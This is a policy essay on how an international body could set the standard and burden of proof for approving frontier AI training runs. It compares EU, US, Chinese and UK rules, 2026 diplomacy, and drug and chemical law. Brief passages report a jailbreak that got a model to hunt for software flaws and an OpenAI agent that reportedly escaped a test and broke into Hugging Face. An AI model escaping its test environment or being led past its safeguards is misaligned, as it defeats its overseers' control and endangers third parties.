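# The standard of proof for approving frontier AI among states that judge risk differently

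## What a standard of proof settles and why states disagree about it

A standard of proof is a rule about how convincing the evidence must be before a decision-maker may treat a claim as established. Criminal courts apply one, and so, less openly, do the agencies that license medicines and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) should need permission before they train a new model, and some of them want an international agency to oversee this. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to grant or refuse such permission, but one that did would need a standard of proof that all its member states could accept.

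Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer applies under an international agreement to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Outside testers have spent 3,000 hours attacking the last model's safeguards. They found no method that defeats all of them, though one narrow trick got the model to hunt for software flaws when it should have declined. Forecasts for the larger model range from modest improvement to the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. A rival developer outside the agreement is perhaps six months behind. Three reviewers from three member states accept all the test results but reach different decisions. The first refuses the application because nothing in it rules out the worst forecast. The second approves it because, on her best estimate, the benefits outweigh the harm. The third will approve it only if the applicant keeps the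 finished model away from foreign users, because he is worried about the six-month gap with the rival.

Something similar happened in June 2026, over the release of a model rather than its training. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a "jailbreak", a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that the company studied a demonstration and concluded that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the UK's AI safety institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic said that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked against every safeguard. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so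 it disabled both models for everyone. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* puts the shutdown at 18 days. Most public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, but its complaint is still worth examining. The company said that requiring the industry to meet "this standard" would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

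### Four questions inside one word

"Standard" in that complaint covers four different things, and a drafter has to settle each of them separately.

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In June the burden fell on Anthropic, whose models became unavailable before the government had set out its case in writing. Legislative proposals differ on who should bear it. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk, would prohibit training above a threshold of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety. A bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress does roughly the reverse. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the Commerce Department would have to show federal judges in Washington that there is an imminent risk, and the model would stay in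 use if it could not.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The view that the government was right to carry no burden of proof is different from the view that it should have carried one and met it easily.

Acceptable risk is the level of risk a state is willing to bear, which World Trade Organization (WTO) law calls the "appropriate level of protection". Anthropic's remark that other models could find the same vulnerabilities concerns acceptable risk. It appeals to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, so more proof about the jailbreak would not answer it. A state can turn acceptable risk into a risk limit by specifying a probability, a harm and a period. The bill before Congress, as Truthout describes it, specifies the harm (at least 50 people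 killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes) but gives no probability, only the word "imminent".

The standard of review is how closely a tribunal re-examines someone else's decision. A court might ask whether the June order was correct, or only whether a reasonable official could have issued it on the information available. An order can easily fail one test and pass the other. One point the episode left open, according to Biometric Update, is how anyone could review the restriction.

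A hypothetical example shows why it matters to keep these apart. Suppose the burden of proof is on the applicant, and the reviewers are 80% confident that a planned run has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills a thousand people within five years, but only 40% confident that the chance is below one in a million.

| Member (invented) | Risk limit | Confidence required | Confidence reached | Verdict |
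|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 in 10,000 | 75% | 80% | approve |
| Y | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 80% | refuse |
| Z | 1 in 1,000,000 | 75% | 40% | refuse |

Y and Z vote the same way for different reasons. If the true chance is about 1 in 100,000, further testing can persuade Y, because Y accepts that level of risk and only wants to be surer of it. The same testing will strengthen Z's opposition. Z needs either a safer plan or a higher tolerance for risk, and the latter is a political decision, not one for the reviewers. A negotiator who hears only "the evidence is insufficient" from both delegations will misjudge what each would need to reach a deal.

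### What reviewers do when the evidence runs out

Regulators differ most when something important is unknown, as it usually is for frontier AI, and less when the evidence is complete. Three traditions of regulation have different rules for deciding in that situation. These traditions are ideal types, and actual states mix them.

A precautionary reviewer withholds approval, but the precautionary principle has weaker and stronger forms, and people who invoke it often switch between them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) defends the weaker form as a general principle of international law, under which states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty where delay may have irreversible consequences. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but does not settle how a reviewer should decide an application. The stronger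 form does, because it shifts the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) interprets the principle as requiring those who want to build artificial general intelligence to demonstrate that the risks are manageable, and adds that this is not an absolute prohibition. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, describes a version under which promoters are also expected to provide evidence of benefit.

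The strong form stops short of a prohibition in practice only if someone can meet the burden of proof. *Taking control*, which favours placing that burden on developers, concedes that AI experts do not currently know how to show affirmative safety. If that is still true, requiring proof before approval amounts to a prohibition for now. A precautionary state may be content with that, but it would be more honest to say so in the negotiation. Otherwise, other members will agree to the standard believing that a careful applicant can meet it.

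A cost-benefit reviewer compares expected gains with expected losses, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Where evidence is missing, the reviewer uses a best estimate rather than treating the gap as a reason to refuse, and asks whether waiting for a better estimate is worth the delay. Taken strictly, the method hardly needs a burden of proof, because there is always some estimate on which to decide. But a burden still arises over who must supply the estimates and whose count when they conflict. The main difficulty is making reliable estimates. Druzin and colleagues note that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human existence, let alone on how probable that threat is. With a harm that large, a modest change in the estimated probability can reverse the decision.

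These two traditions overlap more than their advocates suggest. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) gives three conditions for applying the precautionary principle in European law: scientific uncertainty about a harm, a harm that is serious or irreversible, and inaction that carries greater risk than proportionate preventive measures. The third condition requires comparing consequences, so a reviewer who applies it is already doing some cost-benefit analysis, though from a different starting point.

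A security-driven reviewer asks how the decision will affect the state's position against its rivals. The June order is the clearest recent case. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export-control powers on a particular frontier model on national security grounds, and the deciding issue was who could use the models. This reasoning can favour either fast approval, to stay ahead, or a strict regime. For instance, *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed American scheme for licensing frontier AI, argues for licensing partly as a way to protect models from theft and sustain a "peerless" domestic industry. When the evidence is incomplete, the reviewer has to guess both how dangerous the model is and how far the rival has got.

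President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and intended to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). At the Security Council that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's representative called for restrictions and close cooperation and accused "certain major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority. A call for restrictions can come from real worry about safety, but one would also expect it from a state that is behind, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive is at work.

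The security-driven tradition is the hardest to fit under a common standard. A precautionary reviewer and a cost-benefit reviewer might well agree about an application if the evidence were good enough. But two security-driven reviewers from rival states have a reason to disagree however good the evidence is, because a training run that strengthens one state weakens the other. The exception is when a danger threatens both states, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.

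Expert advice would not remove the disagreement either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the computing power used in training and lets a council of experts decide when to relax the cap. He argues that a signatory might reject the council's verdict because it weighs the risks differently, caring more about mass unemployment, say, and less about rogue systems, or because it is more or less conservative than the council. In both cases the state could accept every factual finding and still object. Finke expects states to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join because of it.

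### Approving a training run, and the two ways to get it wrong

Training is the long computation that produces a model, and approval would come before it starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how national regulators could introduce this requirement in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected capabilities, its protection against theft and the plans for testing. This could be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Eventually the regulator would have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The run would not go ahead if the applicant could not assure the regulator that the risks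 were low enough. Releasing the finished model would require separate permission later. *Certified Safe* links the two decisions by having the regulator approve a plan for safe and secure training, work out during the run what the model must satisfy before deployment, and certify the model afterwards if it does.

Belfield's rule puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the usual reason, that developers have much better information than regulators do. But before training, even the developer's information is limited. People often learn what a model can do only once it exists, as Belfield points out, which is why regulators have used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Because the model doesn't exist yet, the reviewer cannot test it and instead reads a file describing a predecessor, a plan and a set of forecasts.

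A reviewer relying on evidence of that kind will sometimes approve a dangerous run or refuse a safe one. Finke describes the same two errors for his treaty, whose signatories might lift the cap while the danger remains or keep it after safe development has become possible. He expects companies with money at stake to work to satisfy whatever condition the treaty sets, regardless of its purpose, and thinks other actors may spend resources to keep the limits in place after they are no longer needed.

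Wrongful approvals are easier to notice than wrongful refusals. Once a dangerous model is trained, an accident or a failed test may expose the danger. A refused training run leaves nothing to examine, so nobody finds out that it would have been harmless, and the applicant cannot prove it. A reviewing body that learned only from its visible mistakes would therefore tend to grow stricter over time, even if it had not been too lenient at first. With the same evidence, requiring more confidence before approval makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common; only better evidence reduces both. How much confidence to require depends on how much worse one error is than the other, and the traditions also disagree about that. A precautionary reviewer fears approving a dangerous model most. A cost-benefit reviewer counts both errors, and a security-driven reviewer may regard refusal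 as the dangerous choice if a rival is free to go ahead.

### What exists in place of such a body

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it places no duty on states aimed at general-purpose models. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a statement, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The statement does not mention approving training runs. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*,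 22 leaders backed it at its launch, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France, and it neither creates an agency nor makes testing mandatory. A French-led declaration that several governments signed alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft is also voluntary, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports. In June, OpenAI had called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo.

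Even Belfield's plan, which includes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, leaves national regulators to approve training runs. The agency would harmonize and monitor their regimes, and a state whose regime it had not certified could not import advanced chips.

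## What the likely member states already require

If national regulators approved frontier AI, as in Belfield's plan, negotiators of an international standard would start from the rules those regulators already apply. Developers don't need permission to train a model in the European Union, the United States, China or the United Kingdom. The rules there mostly concern release, and they differ on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Even within one jurisdiction, that can depend on which decision officials are making.

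| Decision | Who has to show what | If the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU: do the strictest duties apply? | The developer, that a model above the computing threshold is an exception | The duties apply |
| EU: is the risk acceptable? | The developer, by criteria that it sets itself | A safety margin counts against the model |
| EU: must a model leave the market? | The Commission, that this is necessary | The model stays |
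| US: executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody; developers may offer access for testing | The developer decides |
| US: export directive of 12 June 2026 | The developer, that it should have a licence | Foreign users have no access |
| China: may a service open to the public? | The provider, that the service meets the security rules | The provider has not met its duty |
| UK: pre-release testing | Nobody; developers may offer access for testing | The developer decides |

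### The European Union

The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model stays in the class, so the burden of proof at this step is on the developer.

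Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, says the Act also requires the use of outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

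The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, comes closest to setting a standard of proof. Signatories set their own acceptance criteria, normally as tiers of capability, and commit to proceeding with development or release only if they find the risks acceptable. When they apply the criteria, they must include a "safety margin" that allows for weaknesses in the tests, improvements in the model after testing, and the chance that someone gets round the safeguards.

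Suppose a developer decides that any model able to complete 60% of a set of cyberattack exercises would need stronger protection than the developer can yet provide. Its new model completes 52%, but the testers think a more skilled attempt to draw out the model's abilities might add 10 points. The model passes without a margin but fails with a 10-point margin, which brings its score to 62%. The margin therefore acts partly as a burden of proof, because uncertainty about the tests counts against the model. However, the Code requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk, and the developer proposes it. A competitor with the same test result could argue for a 5-point margin, which would bring its score to 57%, and go ahead.

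The burden of proof shifts to the European Commission when it wants a model off the market, and the model remains available until the Commission acts. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission request risk-reducing measures where its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For a recall, the harsher remedy, the Act requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate.

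The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has so far mostly asked questions. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such incidents. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission still had no overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step.

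It is also uncertain whether the Act covers such incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests under real conditions, and that specialists therefore doubted that it applied. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. The dispute matters more for training than for testing, because a training run normally happens entirely before release. The Code's undertaking about development covers earlier stages, but it binds only the developers who sign.

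### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The same section disclaims any authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance to develop or release a model, so the order gives the government no power to hold back a model if its testers have doubts.

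Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the letter to a 24-hour scramble. Amazon researchers had reportedly found the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive had passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear whether any third party checked the claim.

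A licence requirement normally puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who has to satisfy the licensing authority. But according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and a company cannot address a concern without knowing what it is. The company then bears the burden of proof with no set standard to meet, and the restriction lasts until the government changes its mind.

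The legal basis was also in doubt. The government relied on export-control law, and lawyers disagree about whether that law covers a foreigner's use of a model that runs on American servers, since the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's statutory powers. Rasser mentions the theory that the order was retaliation after a quarrel over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models, which had led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk in March. His own argument, which does not depend on that theory, is that even a sound technical case needed an established procedure for testing it. He proposes a statutory review agency whose findings allied countries could eventually recognise.

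Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, alleges more broadly in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The June letter fits that description, but one well-documented case does not establish a regular practice, and ARI has its own legislation to promote.

Its proposal contains two opposite rules for inconclusive evidence. The government could halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court, where they would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period. In an ordinary dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer would have to stop until the dispute was resolved. This combination may be sensible,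 given how easily a government could abuse emergency powers, but it means the proposal is precautionary about ordinary disputes and not about keeping emergency orders in force.

In addition to federal policy, three U.S. states have passed laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and handling the risks of their models. Developers do not have to show that these frameworks are adequate, and as ARI points out, the laws do not guarantee that they are.

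The White House has since added voluntary commitments. President Trump and several leading AI companies signed an accord in September. In October, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described a White House document on frontier responsibilities as a path towards self-regulation. Neither the accord nor the document changes who wins when a company and an official disagree about the evidence.

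### China and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, put more of the burden on the provider. Before opening a service that could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Much of the authorities' concern is with prohibited content, including content that threatens state power. The measures do not cover developers who build models without offering them to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model and use it internally without having to file anything under these rules.

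A Chinese delegation would thus have experience requiring companies to submit evidence in advance, which American federal officials largely lack. But that evidence concerns whether a chatbot refuses to produce forbidden text, and a reviewer can learn little from it about whether a planned model could carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers agree to it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The institute can report weaknesses and recommend remedies, but no British statute makes release conditional on its findings. Voluntary testing may give the institute better access than a suspicious company would allow an inspector. It also means that the United Kingdom has not had to decide how much evidence would justify refusing a model, so its technical expertise would help an international body more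 than its legal precedents would.

### What the diplomacy of 2026 produced

The Call for Control, a statement that Finland and Norway launched in September, calls for more than most of these governments require at home. It includes mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. Its endorsers include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Japan and India were among the governments missing at its launch. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, did not endorse it but said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

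Singapore then proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Its foreign minister suggested beginning with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting, arguing that states do not trust one another enough for much else. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support by 23 November. States would still have to settle in the convention whether one jurisdiction must recognise an evaluation done in another. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends at the end of the year, has asked member states to develop, within the next year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight.

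A Russian draft resolution is also due before the General Assembly in December. The Assembly's Second Committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. TASS, the Russian state news agency, listed China, India and Brazil among the supporters. The vote does not show how much risk each government would accept from a training run. The draft excludes military uses, and Western governments' main objections concerned technology sharing and a passage against monopolising technology, according to CNews, whose account of the dispute comes largely from a Russian diplomat.

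The talks between the United States and China came closer to discussing evidence. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with its next meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. They did not make clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would have been a modest step towards a common standard, since reviewers can hardly agree on how convincing a test result is without knowing how the other side produced it.

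Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent mainly reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention testing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements after the talks included the military understanding ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. The Chinese account of the meeting promised, in general terms, more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

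The incident channel could still matter for a future standard. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An international reviewer would have a similar problem whenever the evidence for an application came from a laboratory that another member regarded as part of a hostile state.

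### Whether states have fixed attitudes to risk

The law partly supports the common view that Europe is precautionary, America is permissive and China puts security first. Biometric Update summarises a comparison of American, European and Saudi rules by the researcher Federico Fusco, who found that they range from a voluntary US federal process under the June executive order to binding duties under the EU's AI Act. But he also found binding duties in California, so part of the supposed transatlantic difference exists within the United States.

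What governments did in 2026 fits this picture less well. The American government imposed the most drastic restriction on a released model, without setting out its evidence. The Commission, which has express powers to withdraw models, sent requests for information instead. European legislators also accepted some risk to the public when technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, were late. The EU postponed the main duties on these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, legislators would have kept such systems off the market until the standards were ready.

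A single American administration acted in two traditions within ten days. The executive order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and leaves release to the developer, which is close to what a cost-benefit reviewer would want if he expected delay to do more harm than good. The export directive was driven by security concerns. The order had already combined the two approaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack, and the order gave an intelligence agency the power to classify models. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but after the Shenzhen meeting he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

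France is subject to the same AI Act as Germany and Spain, but the German and Spanish leaders endorsed the Call for Control at its launch and the French president did not. Sharing a law on risk evidently did not give the three governments a common position. However, a missing signature is weak evidence of what a government believes. France may object to the timing or the drafting, it has led a voluntary declaration of its own, and the Call remains open for signature.

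The kind of harm may be a better guide to how much proof a state will require than the state's reputation. American officials demanded very little proof when they feared that foreigners would misuse a model's cyber capabilities, yet federal policy leaves most other risks to developers. Chinese regulators want evidence in advance about public services and much less about models used only inside a company. These few cases cover a short period and do not show how the same governments treat food, medicines or reactors. But they suggest that a negotiator should ask each delegation about particular harms before assuming that it belongs to one tradition. A state that refuses a general burden of proof on developers might still accept one for models that could help an attacker break into a power grid.

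## Deciding who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides an application only when the evidence convinces reviewers neither that the training run is safe enough nor that it is too dangerous. The standard of proof affects how many applications fall into this group. Suppose reviewers must be 90% confident of a claim before they accept it. If the applicant has to prove that a run is within the risk limit, reviewers approve it only when they think the probability that it is within the limit is at least 90%. If the regulator has to prove that the run exceeds the limit, they refuse it only when that probability is 10% or less. Between 10% and 90%, the outcome depends on who bears the burden. For any required confidence *s* above one half, this band has a width of 2*s* − 1, so it covers nine-tenths of the scale at 95% and shrinks to nothing as *s* approaches 50%. A state that argues for a higher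 standard of proof therefore also makes it matter more who bears the burden, perhaps without meaning to.

The burden of proof affects more decisions when the science is less settled. Suppose a regulator in a mature industry receives 100 applications, of which 60 are clearly acceptable, 30 clearly unacceptable and 10 uncertain. Moving the burden from the regulator to the applicant changes ten decisions. Now suppose the 100 applications are to train frontier models, and 15 are clearly acceptable, 5 clearly unacceptable and 80 uncertain. If 8 of the uncertain runs are dangerous, putting the burden on the applicant stops those 8 along with 72 harmless ones, while putting it on the regulator lets all 80 go ahead.

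Nobody has measured the real proportions for frontier AI, but the uncertain group is likely to be large, partly because reviewers have no model to test before training and partly because other evidence is missing. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence a developer might offer and conceded that some of the most useful kinds did not exist yet. Research into the inner workings of models had not produced findings that would much strengthen a safety argument, and nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. A year later, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) still expressed doubt that developers could produce watertight safety cases for very advanced models before training them.

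### Producing evidence and persuading the reviewer

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. One party often bears both, but a treaty could separate them. It could require developers to run specified tests and hand over the results, while allowing reviewers to refuse a complete application only if they find the training run too dangerous. Reviewers would then have to approve a complete application with ambiguous results, but would refuse one that left results out.

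This distinction clears up a dispute about AI companies' voluntary policies. Under a "responsible scaling policy", a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises safeguards that depend on the results. *Taking control* objects that such policies reverse the normal burden of proof, because development continues until auditors have clear evidence that a model is already dangerous. A company might reply that it pays for most of the testing. Both can be right, since the company produces evidence but doesn't have to persuade anyone that the next model will be safe.

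The burden can also shift partway through a decision, as it does under the EU's AI Act once a model crosses the computing threshold. In WTO disputes, the complaining state must make a plausible case before the other side has to answer it. A body that approved training runs could shift the burden based on test results. For example, it could require the applicant's latest model to attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. If the model failed, reviewers would have to show why its successor was too dangerous to train. If it succeeded, the applicant would have to show why the successor was safe enough to train.

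A shifting burden like this works only if reviewers can tell whether the condition for shifting it is met. If the proof depends on tests that a developer may choose not to run, the burden may never shift, a problem American chemicals law had for forty years.

### What happened with drugs and chemicals

American drug law has tried both arrangements. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer's application took effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time. Since Congress amended the law in 1962, a new drug has needed the FDA's approval before it can be sold, and the manufacturer has had to show that it is safe and supply substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA must refuse approval if it has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe. The manufacturer therefore bears the burdens of both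 production and persuasion. Critics have long complained that this keeps useful medicines from patients, which is the drawback one would expect. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer often doesn't know what kind of study will satisfy the regulator.

For industrial chemicals, Congress did nearly the opposite, putting most of the burden on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the results. Before the EPA could require a company to test a chemical already in use, it had to find that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies produced it in large quantities with substantial exposure. The agency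 therefore often needed evidence of risk before it could require companies to provide any. Each rule requiring tests could take two to ten years. By 2009 the EPA had ordered tests on about 200 of the roughly 80,000 chemicals in use and had restricted only five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals. The number restricted was still five in GAO's 2013 update, also titled *Chemical Regulation*.

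Reviewing a new chemical is closer to approving a training run. Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before they started production and include whatever data they already had. About 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data. Companies had little reason to collect any, because tests could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take more than a year, and the law obliged them to report evidence of substantial risk if they found it. The EPA instead compared each new chemical with others of similar molecular structure. A reviewer who judged a planned AI model by its predecessor would be using much the same method.

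The law allowed the EPA to restrict a new chemical because there was too little information to evaluate it, but the agency rarely used its authority to obtain more information. A regulator that must act before a deadline to stop something may let most things through, even when the law allows it to count missing evidence against the applicant.

TSCA required the EPA to justify its choice of remedy as well as prove that a substance was dangerous. The agency spent ten years on an asbestos ban and reviewed more than 100 studies of the health risks. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, largely because the EPA had not shown that a milder measure would be inadequate. A treaty that allowed refusals only when they were "necessary" could create the same difficulty, since an applicant could always argue that reviewers should have approved the run with conditions.

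The burden of proof was not the only reason the EPA restricted so few chemicals. TSCA also required the agency to weigh costs against benefits, and courts reviewed its rules more strictly than they review most regulations. The number of restrictions also cannot be used to work out how many of the untested chemicals were harmful. The figures on testing are better evidence of the burden's effect, because they show directly what happens when companies do not have to produce data. Congress amended the law in 2016, after years of such criticism.

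The EU's chemicals law, REACH, gives companies much more of the work. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) compared it with TSCA less than three months after it took effect, so the comparison covers REACH's design, not its results. Companies must supply data on the chemicals they produce above certain volumes. If the authorities list a chemical as of very high concern, a company must obtain authorisation to keep using it, generally by showing that it can adequately control the risks. The burden of proof therefore shifts to the company after a scientific finding of likely harm. A company that cannot show adequate control may still obtain authorisation if the social and economic benefits exceed the risks and there is no suitable alternative. An AI treaty with a similar exception might be easier for cost-benefit states to accept, but applicants would probably rely on the exception whenever their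 evidence of safety was weak.

### Whether international law already puts the burden on the developer

The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) contains the strongest wording in international law in favour of precautionary states. Before an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature goes ahead, its proponents must examine it exhaustively and demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the potential harm is "not fully understood", the activity should not proceed. Taken literally, this would stop most new technologies, and certainly a frontier training run if the same rule applied to human safety.

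The UN General Assembly adopted the Charter by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, according to its voting record. The United States voted against it, while China, France, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom voted in favour. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so voting for the Charter committed a government to very little. The vote therefore does not show that those that voted in favour would accept such a rule for their own AI companies.

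A binding treaty on dumping waste at sea goes almost as far, though in a much narrower field. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016) gives the original text of the treaty, usually called the London Protocol. It prohibits dumping any waste except seven listed categories, such as dredged material, sewage sludge and fish waste. Even these need a permit from a national authority, which must refuse if the waste is too poorly described for its effects to be assessed.

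States also have to draw up lists of harmful substances, each with an upper concentration level and an optional lower one. Waste above the upper level may not go into the sea unless treatment makes it acceptable. Waste below the lower level is of little concern, and anything in between needs a more detailed assessment. The permitted list thus settles many cases without argument about evidence, so the authorities can concentrate on the uncertain ones.

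This would be harder to copy for AI. Sewage sludge is much the same from year to year, but two models trained with the same method can differ greatly in what they can do. A list of permitted kinds of training run might include dangerous runs, and it would leave out any harmless new method until the members amended the list. States could accept a default ban on dumping partly because they had other ways to get rid of waste, which the Protocol requires applicants to consider first. A developer that wants the most capable model has no obvious substitute for training it.

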